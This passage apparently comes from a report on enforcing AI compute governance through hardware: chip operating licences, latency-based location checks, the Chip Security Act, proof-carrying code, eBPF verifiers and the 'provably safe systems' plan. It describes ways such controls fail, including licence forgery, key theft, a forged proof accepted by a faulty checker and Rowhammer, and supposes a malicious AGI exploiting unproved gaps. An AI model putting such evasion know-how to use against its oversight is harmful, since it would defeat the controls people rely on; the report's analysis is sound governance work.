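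Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks hold only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who takes a chip apart finds no secret for signing licences. Petrie mainly aims to stop a covert project with around a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. The paper treats protection against a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious goal.

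Some of the blocks could work without public-key cryptography, in case somebody breaks it. In one version, the issuer and the block share 10,000 secret binary digits. Each nonce specifies 50 of them, and a valid licence has to list their values. After 100 monthly licences, including some spares for restarts, an eavesdropper would know at most half the digits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 to forge a licence. That takes up to 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block allows one attempt per second. An attacker who could keep requesting new nonces until an easy one came up would need less time.

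All these designs leave open who gets a licence, a question Petrie excludes. Petrie mentions domestic regulators, or countries that have signed an agreement, as possible issuers. In CNAS's plan, the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences.

### Finding out where a chip is

In Petrie's design, licence requests will probably pass through the chip's owner. A company that had secretly sold some of its accelerators could keep requesting licences for them and forward the replies to the buyer, and the issuer would see no difference. CNAS therefore says that operating licences need ownership tracking and, where necessary, inspections. Another option is to make the chip provide evidence of its location.

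One method measures how quickly the chip answers a message. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore receives a valid answer from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light. The owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than these limits allow.

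A quick answer is thus good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted its private key, but a slow one could come from either a smuggled chip or a congested network. The check also doesn't identify the chip's user. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in Singapore over the internet would pass, because the chips are in Singapore. Congress is considering separate restrictions on such rentals, and Eastland reports that the Commerce Department took a first step against them in November 2026.

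Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can already estimate the location of accelerators, using a program that the owner installs on the computers containing them. According to Nvidia, the program reports temperature, power use and errors, and on the two newest generations of chip it also provides a signed attestation of the chip's configuration. The previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200, doesn't support this attestation. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says that Nvidia estimates location from communication delays, about as accurately as looking up an internet address. That is usually enough to identify a country, but not a building.

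The service was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, and its software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia expanded its export compliance programs and made the service compulsory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 accelerators and that Nvidia has announced no penalty for customers who refuse. Since the software only reads data, an accelerator would presumably keep working if its owner removed the software. Nvidia can press customers to comply because they want to buy more chips.

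### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have taken up location checks but not operating licences. The first version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved a revised companion bill 42 to 0 the following March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose agreement was needed accepted the measure's inclusion in the annual defence bill. It was not yet law when Eastland described these negotiations the next day, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

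The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the text as a member offered it in June, and Eastland's sources say later negotiations changed little. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose among on-site audits, statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks using a landmark server, and other methods that give similar confidence. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met. Chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres would be exempt.

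The amendment also states that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area. Nor does it direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This does not ban operating licences, since the department would keep its other powers over exports. But under the bill itself, a chip that failed its location check could keep working. The department might receive a report and punish the person responsible under export law, if that person was within its reach.

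The bill's deadlines have also lengthened. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a writer who claims no legal expertise, compared the 2025 version with the one from March 2026. The deadline for the first mechanisms had grown from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive for about four years, and the department would no longer have to require them. Rehman also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which would let a company move chips around before a scheduled visit. Rehman proposes random or very short-notice inspections, as in nuclear inspection, but the department could already use these under the "periodic" wording.

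The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision about neoclouds a few weeks later makes Foster's account more believable, at least for approximate location.

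### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia is much more hostile to off-switches. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that any built-in control for disabling a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that let the government obtain the keys to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged trust. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

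Parts of this argument do not apply to an operating licence. Nvidia describes secret mechanisms that act without the user's knowledge, but buyers of a licensed chip would know about the check, and outsiders could examine its design. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to private data, but a licence does not need that access. Petrie concedes, however, that sending nonces out of a secure data centre, around 10 kilobytes at a time, may raise fears that they carry hidden information.

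The point about a single failure is stronger. Thousands of security blocks make it harder to unlock a chip without permission, but they may all accept licences from the same issuer, and they will enforce the decisions of anyone who takes over that issuer. The parking-brake comparison also holds, because the licence exists to let somebody other than the owner stop the machine. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its chips, and an unexpected shutdown in any of these could kill people. CNAS would reduce the risk by using licences mainly on specialised data-centre chips, but some essential services run in data centres too.

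Before Nvidia published its statement, Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The Cyberspace Administration of China had accused the company of building kill switches into its accelerators, according to Heise's *Nvidia's response to China*. Nvidia denied this and published its statement in English and Chinese.

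An American operating licence would make the accusation true, because a country that bought the chips would depend on a foreign issuer for permission to keep using them. That country would have good reason to develop its own. CNAS hopes the licences would instead reduce that incentive by letting American companies sell to customers who currently face a ban. That might persuade a private company in a third country, but it is less likely to persuade a government that expects a conflict with the United States.

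### What the issuer can judge, and how it can fail

An official who issues licences can consider the applicant's intent. Training a model on biological data may require the same calculations whether the aim is to design vaccines or toxins, and a chip cannot distinguish between the two. An official can ask who the applicant is, read the research plan and speak to people who know the laboratory. The official may still be deceived, but has evidence that no automatic check of the program would provide.

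An issuer can also react to something nobody foresaw. Petrie imagines a leading developer discovering that a common training method produces power-seeking AI systems capable of developing biological weapons. The issuer could stop renewing licences for large training runs, and the chips would stop within days. Nobody would first have to define the dangerous method precisely enough for a machine to recognise it, a task Russell considers very difficult.

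The same discretion allows an issuer to refuse for bad reasons. An official might favour a well-connected company, punish a critic or leave an application unanswered, and the applicant's chips would stop before a court could hear the case. Ordinary licensing law offers some remedies, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Holders of operating licences would also need their chips to keep working during an appeal, except in an emergency. Each of these protections slows revocation, so a legislature would have to decide how much delay to accept.

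An honest issuer may come under pressure from its own government, which could threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. With a quorum signature, any three of five key holders can approve a licence, so no single government could issue or block one alone. This helps only if the holders are independent of one another.

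Accidents could be as damaging as coercion. If the connection to the issuer fails, chips stop as their allowances run out, even though nobody has broken a rule. Petrie proposes making licences last for days and preparing other ways to deliver them, including satellite links and hand-carried storage devices. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would be disabled permanently, so the issuer should keep encrypted backups in several places. Faulty security blocks could also stop legitimate work, though Petrie expects the usual chip design tests to limit that risk.

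If the key were stolen instead, the thief could sign unlimited licences, and the chips would accept them as genuine. Petrie recommends keeping the key in tamper-resistant devices, dividing control of it among several parties, and using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of the chips. The manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuit, which prevents an owner from substituting another key but also prevents the issuer from replacing it after a theft. The affected chips would therefore accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked.

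## Running only code that carries a proof

In proof-carrying code, the sender attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a stated policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before it runs the program. The sender can stay anonymous, and because checking a proof does not require a signing key, nobody can get programs accepted by stealing one.

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the technique in the mid-1990s. They wanted an operating system's kernel to run programs from strangers at full speed without risking its own memory. They expected a signature to be quicker to check than a proof (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996), but it would not have been enough, because it shows only who approved a program. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) adds that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

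### From policy to proof

The method has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It says what a program may do, what the program can rely on when it starts, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The sender derives a logical statement from the program and the policy. If this statement, the verification condition, is true, the program can never break the policy.
3. The sender finds a proof of the condition and ships it with the program.
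4. The receiver derives the condition again from the program that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes exactly this statement.
5. If it does, the receiver runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The receiver repeats the derivation because a dishonest sender could otherwise attach a flawless proof of some unrelated statement.

### A small example

Suppose a kernel lets other people's programs look up items in a list. It gives each program two integers, the list's length *n* and the requested position *i*, counted from 0. The policy allows the program to read any item *k* with 0 ≤ *k* < *n*, and nothing else. There is no guarantee that *i* is in this range, so it might be negative or too large.

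The program therefore tests *i* before it reads anything. The right-hand column shows what must be true before each line runs for the rest of the program to be safe.

| Line | Instruction | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If *i* < 0, go to line 5 | If *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, the program may read item *i* |
| 2 | If *i* ≥ *n*, go to line 5 | If *i* < *n*, the program may read item *i* |
| 3 | Read item *i* | The program may read item *i* |
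| 4 | Return the item | None |
| 5 | Return 0 | None |

The receiver fills in this column from the bottom up. Returning a value is always safe, so the last two lines require nothing. Line 3 is safe only if the program may read item *i*. The program gets from line 2 to line 3 only when *i* < *n*, so the requirement before line 2 applies only in that case, and line 1 adds the case *i* ≥ 0 in the same way. The verification condition says that the policy guarantees the requirement before line 1:

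For any *n*, if the program may read every item *k* with 0 ≤ *k* < *n*, then it may read any item *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < *n*.

The proof is short:

1. Assume that the program may read every item *k* with 0 ≤ *k* < *n*.
2. Assume that *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*.
3. Replace *k* with *i* in step 1. If 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, the program may read item *i*.
4. By steps 2 and 3, the program may read item *i*.

Now suppose an attacker deletes line 2, the test that *i* is not too large. The receiver then derives a new condition that the program must be allowed to read item *i* whenever *i* ≥ 0. The old proof also assumes *i* < *n*, which the new condition doesn't supply, so the check fails. The attacker can't prove the new condition, because it is false. For example, if *n* is 3 and *i* is 7, the program would read an item that the policy forbids it to read.

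If the attacker instead changes line 5 to return 1, the condition stays the same and the old proof still works. The receiver will run the altered program, which obeys the policy but no longer does what its author intended. A receiver who needs the author's exact program still has to check a signature or a hash.

Policies can be more detailed than this one. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, each entry in a kernel table has a tag and a piece of data, and a program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. They wrote a seven-instruction program for this policy and rearranged its instructions as an optimising compiler might. Their checker verified the program's proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

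### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. The kernel runs them thousands of times a second, so speed matters. Necula and Lee's policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. Filters could jump only forwards, so they were guaranteed to finish.

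They wrote four filters by hand in machine code for the DEC Alpha, a fast workstation of the time, and measured the computing resources needed to check each one.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
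| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| Packets for one numbered port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Once the kernel had checked them, the filters ran faster than versions made with three other methods, on a recording of 200,000 packets from the university's network:

- The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), then the standard method, interprets a filter one instruction at a time and checks each memory access as it happens. It was about ten times slower.
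- Software fault isolation inserts extra tests into the program before every risky memory access. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster.
- Modula-3 is a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors and adds tests for others. Its filters were also slower, and the kernel had to trust the compiler.

Checking the proof added a one-off delay that the other methods mostly avoided. For the last filter in the table, faster running made up for this delay after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute.

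The comparison with fault isolation is the fairest, because both versions started from the same handwritten code. The Modula-3 filters went through an ordinary compiler, so part of their disadvantage came from less careful optimisation. All four filters were tiny and had no loops, which made their proofs unusually easy to find.

### Why finding a proof is harder than checking it

A checker reads the proof once to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Finding a proof takes longer because the person or program searching for it has to choose which steps to try, and most choices fail. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times as long as the check. At first it also got stuck until a programmer supplied facts about arithmetic.

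Loops make the search much harder. Suppose a program adds up the list by starting with *i* = 0, then repeatedly reading item *i* and increasing *i* by 1 until *i* equals *n*. Inside the loop, the program knows only that *i* is different from *n*, which doesn't rule out a position beyond the end. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop begins another round. Here 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* works, and the checker has to confirm three things:

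- The invariant is true at the start, when *i* is 0, because a list cannot have negative length.
- Each round preserves it. If *i* is at most *n* and different from *n*, then *i* + 1 is still at most *n*.
- It makes the read safe, because *i* ≤ *n* and *i* ≠ *n* together give *i* < *n*.

These checks are easy once somebody has supplied the invariant, but no method finds a suitable invariant for every program. Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

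No filtering algorithm can reject every dangerous program and accept every safe one. This scheme can still work because the receiver only has to check whether a particular proof is correct. The receiver rejects every program without a correct proof, including safe programs whose proofs nobody has found. *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026), a presentation about the code checker in a networking toolkit, describes the same standard, under which the checker may reject some valid programs but must never accept a dangerous one.

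If a safe program fails the check, the programmer can often change it so that it passes. When it is hard to prove that *i* always stays within the list, the programmer can add a test just before the read, as in the small example. This makes the proof easy but the program slightly slower. Proofs can also become impractically long, because in the worst case their length grows exponentially with the length of the program. Necula and Lee did not run into this, but they had tried only small programs.

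### What the receiver still has to trust

The receiver does not have to trust the sender, the sender's compiler or the software that found the proof. It still relies on several other things:

- The policy must say what its writer meant, and its promises must be true. If the kernel passed the wrong value of *n* in the example, a program with a perfect proof could read outside the list.
- The software that derives the verification condition must describe the processor's instructions correctly.
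- The rules of logic must be sound, meaning that they never lead from true statements to a false one.
- The checker must apply those rules correctly. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of code, and they suggested that anyone who distrusted it could write another.
- The hardware must run the checker faithfully and keep the program unchanged after the check.

Foundational proof-carrying code, a later version of the technique, shortens this list of what the receiver has to trust by removing the original checker and the special rules of the safety logic, according to Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte in *Keel* (2026). Necula's 1997 policy, for example, included rules about how a particular compiler stored lists and pairs in memory, and one mistaken rule could have let unsafe programs pass. In the foundational version, the policy contains only general logic, arithmetic and a description of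 what each machine instruction does. Anyone who wants to use a rule about lists has to prove it first. The receiver still needs a checker for the general logic, but that checker doesn't need any rules specific to compilers or programming languages. However, the proofs become more complicated.

With either version, someone still has to write the policy. This was straightforward in Necula and Lee's setting, because the kernel's designers were protecting their own kernel. But a rule that binds the owner of an AI chip has to come from someone other than the owner.

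Necula and Lee suggested one way to change a policy without an authority. The sender could propose a new policy, and the receiver would accept it if it guaranteed everything the receiver's basic notion of safety required. This would let developers adopt stricter or more convenient rules, but relaxing the basic requirement would still need somebody's approval.

### Java and WebAssembly

Several widely used systems check code in a similar way, usually without a full proof. A Java compiler, for example, produces bytecode (instructions for an imaginary machine), which the receiving computer checks before running. The check confirms that the program uses each value according to its type, so the program cannot treat an ordinary number as a memory address. Necula and Lee noted that Java's types cannot express that a position lies within a list, so Java has to test positions while the program runs.

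Since 2006, Java compilers have been able to add a table of the types that the program expects at each place it can jump to. The receiver then only has to check that the table is right, instead of working out the types itself. The table is a small proof that the code follows one fixed policy.

WebAssembly is a format that lets web browsers run programs written in languages such as C. The browser checks the code in one pass to ensure that every instruction receives values of the right type and every jump leads to a permitted place. While the program runs, the browser confines it to its own block of memory, and the program can affect anything outside only through functions the browser gives it.

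Neither check covers what the program is for. A WebAssembly program that secretly mines cryptocurrency can pass as easily as a game, since both may use their own memory correctly. For an AI rule, this kind of check could keep a program inside its assigned memory or away from functions it should not use, but it would not detect a dangerous calculation.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

The system in use that most resembles the packet-filter experiment is eBPF, an extended successor to BPF that lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel for tasks such as managing network traffic and monitoring performance. When somebody loads a program, the kernel's verifier checks that it uses memory safely and eventually stops. The program normally comes without a proof, so the verifier has to work out for itself why the program is safe. Fink (2026) notes in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* that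 the kernel therefore doesn't have to trust a compiler or any other outside software. The drawback is that the verifier is complicated and hard to audit, and it rejects some safe programs.

Cai and colleagues give an example. A program has 800 bytes of space and writes two records into it, one after the other. If the first record takes up *u* bytes, the program lets the second use at most 800 − *u*. The second record therefore ends no later than byte

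*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

The verifier tracks the possible range of each number, but not how the numbers are related. It has the second record starting between 0 and 800, with a length also between 0 and 800. By those ranges, the record could reach byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

Programmers often find such rejections difficult to fix. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, studied 235 of them and found that the error message shows where the verifier stopped, which may not be where the program lost the information the verifier needed. Default-deny routinely causes this difficulty, even when the policy is narrow and the programmers are experienced.

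Proofs can reduce the number of safe programs that the kernel rejects. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to other Linux developers, keeps the existing verifier but adds a step for conditions it cannot settle. The kernel writes down the condition, a large theorem-proving program outside the kernel looks for a proof, and the kernel checks the result. In the example, a proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes shows that the second record cannot go past byte 800.

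In Sun's proposal, the kernel only has to check proofs, which takes far less code than finding them. Theorem provers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. The largest proofs in Sun's tests were 8.4 megabytes, and the checker verified them in less than about 3 seconds. With these proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or about 79%.

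Other researchers want to give proofs a larger role. Wu, Feng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built VEP, a system in which programmers add notes explaining why their code is safe, and a small checker examines the resulting proof. Fink's group in Munich is developing a checker that receives the loop invariants with the program, so it doesn't have to discover them. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs. Fink says defining the policy is a central problem, because the policy has to cover every service the kernel offers and keep up as those services change. An earlier project, ExoBPF, also tried proof-carrying code for eBPF, but according to Cai and colleagues, its proofs became very large and the project ended.

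### Errors in the checker

A verifier protects the kernel only if the verifier is correct. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, report that people had found several errors in the eBPF verifier that could let malicious programs through, some serious enough to enter the public catalogue of security flaws.

A proof checker can have the same problem. Cai and colleagues examined the one in Sun's proposal and found 13 errors. The checker skipped some steps in a proof and accepted whatever the proof claimed there. One rule for comparing the products of two numbers was correct in ordinary arithmetic but not in computer arithmetic. A processor stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, and a result that is too large wraps around. With eight digits, 64 × 2 can come out as −128. Necula and Lee had guarded against this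 in 1996 by attaching a condition even to the rule that *x* + *y* − *y* equals *x*.

One false statement is enough to prove anything, so the faulty rule could have made the check useless. Cai and colleagues used the rule to forge a proof that the checker accepted regardless of the condition being proved.

They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved mathematically that it accepts a proof only if the condition holds. Two of the main parts of this work, which connect the program to its mathematical description and limit its running time and memory, together fill about 65,000 lines. Keel rejected the forged proofs and was 1.3 times as fast as the original overall. Two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, helped the team, which did not need to trust them because Lean, a separate proof assistant, checked every step.

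Keel still relies on some assumptions. The existing eBPF verifier must produce the right condition, a compiler must translate Keel into machine instructions correctly, and the team's descriptions of computer arithmetic and the kernel's services must be accurate. These assumptions are narrower than trusting 5,000 lines of unverified code, but if any of them is wrong, an unsafe program could still get through.

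### A checker in firmware or in circuits

The eBPF verifier is part of the operating system, which the owner of a computer can usually replace. To keep the owner from replacing the checker, a manufacturer could put it in firmware that secure boot protects. The manufacturer could then correct errors like the 13 in Sun's checker by sending out an update, but anyone with the key for signing updates could install a checker that accepts everything.

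The other option is to build the checker into the chip's circuits. *Bouncer* (McMahan, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a design for small devices such as thermostats. Every new program must pass through the checking circuit, because no other part of the chip can write to program memory. If a program fails the check, the circuit doesn't load it, no matter who wrote or signed it. The check doesn't depend on keys or the operating system, so stolen keys and operating system errors don't affect it.

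The circuit checks types, much as Java does, using type information that comes with the program. McMahan and colleagues list 21 kinds of error, such as giving a function too many inputs, that the chip would otherwise have to detect while the program runs. After the check, the only error it still has to detect is running out of memory.

Checking requires little chip area or time. The circuit occupies at most 0.0079 square millimetres, while a large AI accelerator covers around 800. It needs about 60 clock cycles per instruction, so checking a program of 10,000 instructions would take about 600,000 cycles, or 6 milliseconds at 100 megahertz.

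The restriction on programs is more serious. The chip uses Zarf, an unusual machine language that has only three basic instructions and is designed to be easy to analyse. Ordinary programs would have to be translated into Zarf, and existing software for AI accelerators was not designed for anything similar. A manufacturer also cannot repair a circuit after selling the chip, so if the circuit's checking rules contained an error like the one about multiplication, every chip already sold would keep it.

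### Proof-carrying hardware

In most research on proof-carrying hardware, the proof comes with a circuit rather than a program. Some chips, called field-programmable gate arrays, let their owners rearrange the connections between components after manufacture. An owner can download a configuration that turns part of the chip into, say, a video decoder, and may want proof that the new circuit is safe before installing it.

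The survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) lists two early papers on the idea, published by Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner in 2009 and 2010. The second describes prototype tools. *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014) extends the approach to circuits with memory, whose behaviour depends on earlier inputs. The producer uses IC3, an automatic proof method, to find a statement that plays the same role as a loop invariant.

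For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the policy says that it must never show 5. Knowing that it doesn't show 5 now is not enough, because it might show 3 and reach 5 at the next step. The stronger statement that the counter is always even proves that the policy holds, because it is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out 5. IC3 searches for such statements automatically, and the customer only has to make those three simple checks.

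The customer prepares the check from its own policy and applies it to the configuration it received, so an attacker cannot get around the policy by tampering with the circuit or the proof. As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the producer needs no licence or reputation. But the method protects a customer from a bad circuit, whereas Russell's proposal needs a circuit that protects other people from the customer's software. Bouncer comes closer to that, although it checks one fixed set of types on a small processor and cannot verify proofs of whatever policy a regulator might choose.

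## Can an AI system carry a proof of safety?

The proofs in most of these systems cover short programs and simple rules about memory. Russell's proposal needs proofs about AI systems. Such AI systems may have billions of weights, and their dangers depend largely on how people use their answers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, set out a detailed plan for such proofs in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

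### Contracts that machines enforce

The plan relies on what Tegmark and Omohundro call provably compliant hardware. Such a device checks that an action meets a formal specification, a rule precise enough for a computer to apply, before carrying it out. They call this a provable contract. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aeroplane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU that runs only programs with a proof of compliance. A provable contract should make a breach physically impossible, rather than leaving a court to deal with it afterwards, as an ordinary contract does.

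A provable meta-contract restricts how people create or change other contracts. It might define a voting procedure for updating the rule in a GPU, or require every contract to comply with local law. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values.

Tegmark and Omohundro want contracts in many kinds of machine, so that an attacker would have to get past several of them. If terrorists tried to use an AGI to design and release a deadly virus, the design software would reject any design without a safety proof, and the GPUs would not run uncertified AI programs. DNA synthesisers would not make the virus, and drones would not take off to spread it. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to GPUs and the factories that make them.

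They compare the plan to drug approval. Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe. AI developers would face a similar burden, but the law would require all sufficiently powerful hardware to check their proofs automatically.

The comparison with drugs obscures a difference in the evidence. A drug company tests its product on patients rather than deducing from the laws of chemistry that it is safe, and officials decide whether the benefits justify the side effects. An automatic check cannot make that decision. People would have to make it in advance, when they write the specification, and it would have to suit every AI system anyone might later submit.

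### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned weights. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily, and they expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy won't be neural networks. Developers would use a network to discover a method, write it as an ordinary program, and prove that the program is safe.

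For example, suppose a network has learned to sort lists. Researchers examine it and find that it follows Quicksort, a standard sorting method. They write a Quicksort program and prove that its output is always in order and contains exactly the same items as its input. They can then deploy the program instead of the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to extract the method. A language model could write the program directly, or another AI could study the first network's internal calculations, a field called mechanistic interpretability. They concede that an AI may have to reach AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

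In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk to other researchers, Tegmark (2025) compares a neural network to a scientist who has invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. We would ask the scientist to write down the algorithm so that we could verify it, rather than ask him to steer the rocket. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to export a larger share of what they know.

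Sorting suits this approach because it has a short algorithm and an exact definition of success. Translation between languages has no short algorithm and no formal definition of success, and Tegmark and Omohundro say that learned translators outperform anything people know how to program. A translator's skill may consist of millions of small regularities about how people use words, and a program that contained them all might be as hard to analyse as the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the extracted programs to run as efficiently as networks, but an efficient program could still be too complex to verify.

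### What Gödel's theorem shows

Tegmark and Omohundro begin their argument that proof is the only path to controllable AGI with the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorem. Under the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a malicious AGI might find and exploit.

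This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because we can list every state the machine can reach and check each one against the rule. If the earlier counter that goes up by 2 could show only 0 to 7, it would reach 0, 2, 4 and 6, then return to 0. That list is a proof that the counter never shows 5. If a listed state broke the rule, the list would show how the machine reaches it.

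The list of possible states quickly becomes too long to check. Each extra bit of memory doubles it, so a device with just 40 bytes has 2³²⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A short argument, such as the observation that the counter is always even, can sometimes replace the list. But a true property may not have a proof short enough for anyone to find or check.

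If a developer fails to find a proof of safety, the system may have a flaw, or it may be safe for a reason that nobody has discovered or that would take too long to write down. A flaw can also exist without any attacker being able to find it. Tegmark and Omohundro's practical advice still holds, because a default-deny chip can refuse a program that lacks a proof whether or not the program is flawed, although this means refusing some safe programs too.

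A proof also depends on its axioms being true of the machine. In some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads the same row can change data in neighbouring rows, an effect exploited by an attack called Rowhammer. A proof that one program cannot alter another's data would normally assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer makes that assumption false, although every step of the proof is still valid. Omohundro's remedy is to include the electrical effect in the model and prove that programs never read memory in the dangerous pattern. This works only for effects that somebody has already discovered.

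*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. For a chip, an overlooked engineering detail like Rowhammer seems much more likely to be a problem than new physics.

### How well AI systems write verified code

People can verify large programs, but it takes them a very long time. Programmers have proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. Their plan therefore depends on AI systems that can write proofs quickly.

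*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. If a proof checker rejects the result, the model sees the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

One task was to add two binary numbers written as lists of digits. If both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the inputs.

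The tasks used three languages. In Dafny, an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps. Verus also has a solver, but it checks programs in Rust, a language for systems software. Its proofs must also account for numbers that grow too large for the processor. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof itself.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | Large-number arithmetic solved by at least one |
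|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% | 48% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% | 5% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% | 13% |

The figures people usually quote count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. That is reasonable for a chip that checks proofs, because a developer could try several models and would need only one correct proof. But the tasks were small. Most required a single function, and a typical solution took fewer than 100 lines.

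Bursuc and colleagues also found defects in the specifications. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they did not establish what the task's designers had intended.

In his talk, Tegmark also cites a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on an easier test. The 68% is the best single model's score in June 2024, but the 96% combines the successes of several models. It is fairer to compare the 68% with the best single model's score in 2025, which was 89%. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model receives a finished program in this test and must restore missing proof hints, such as loop invariants. That is useful, but much easier than writing a verified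 program from scratch.

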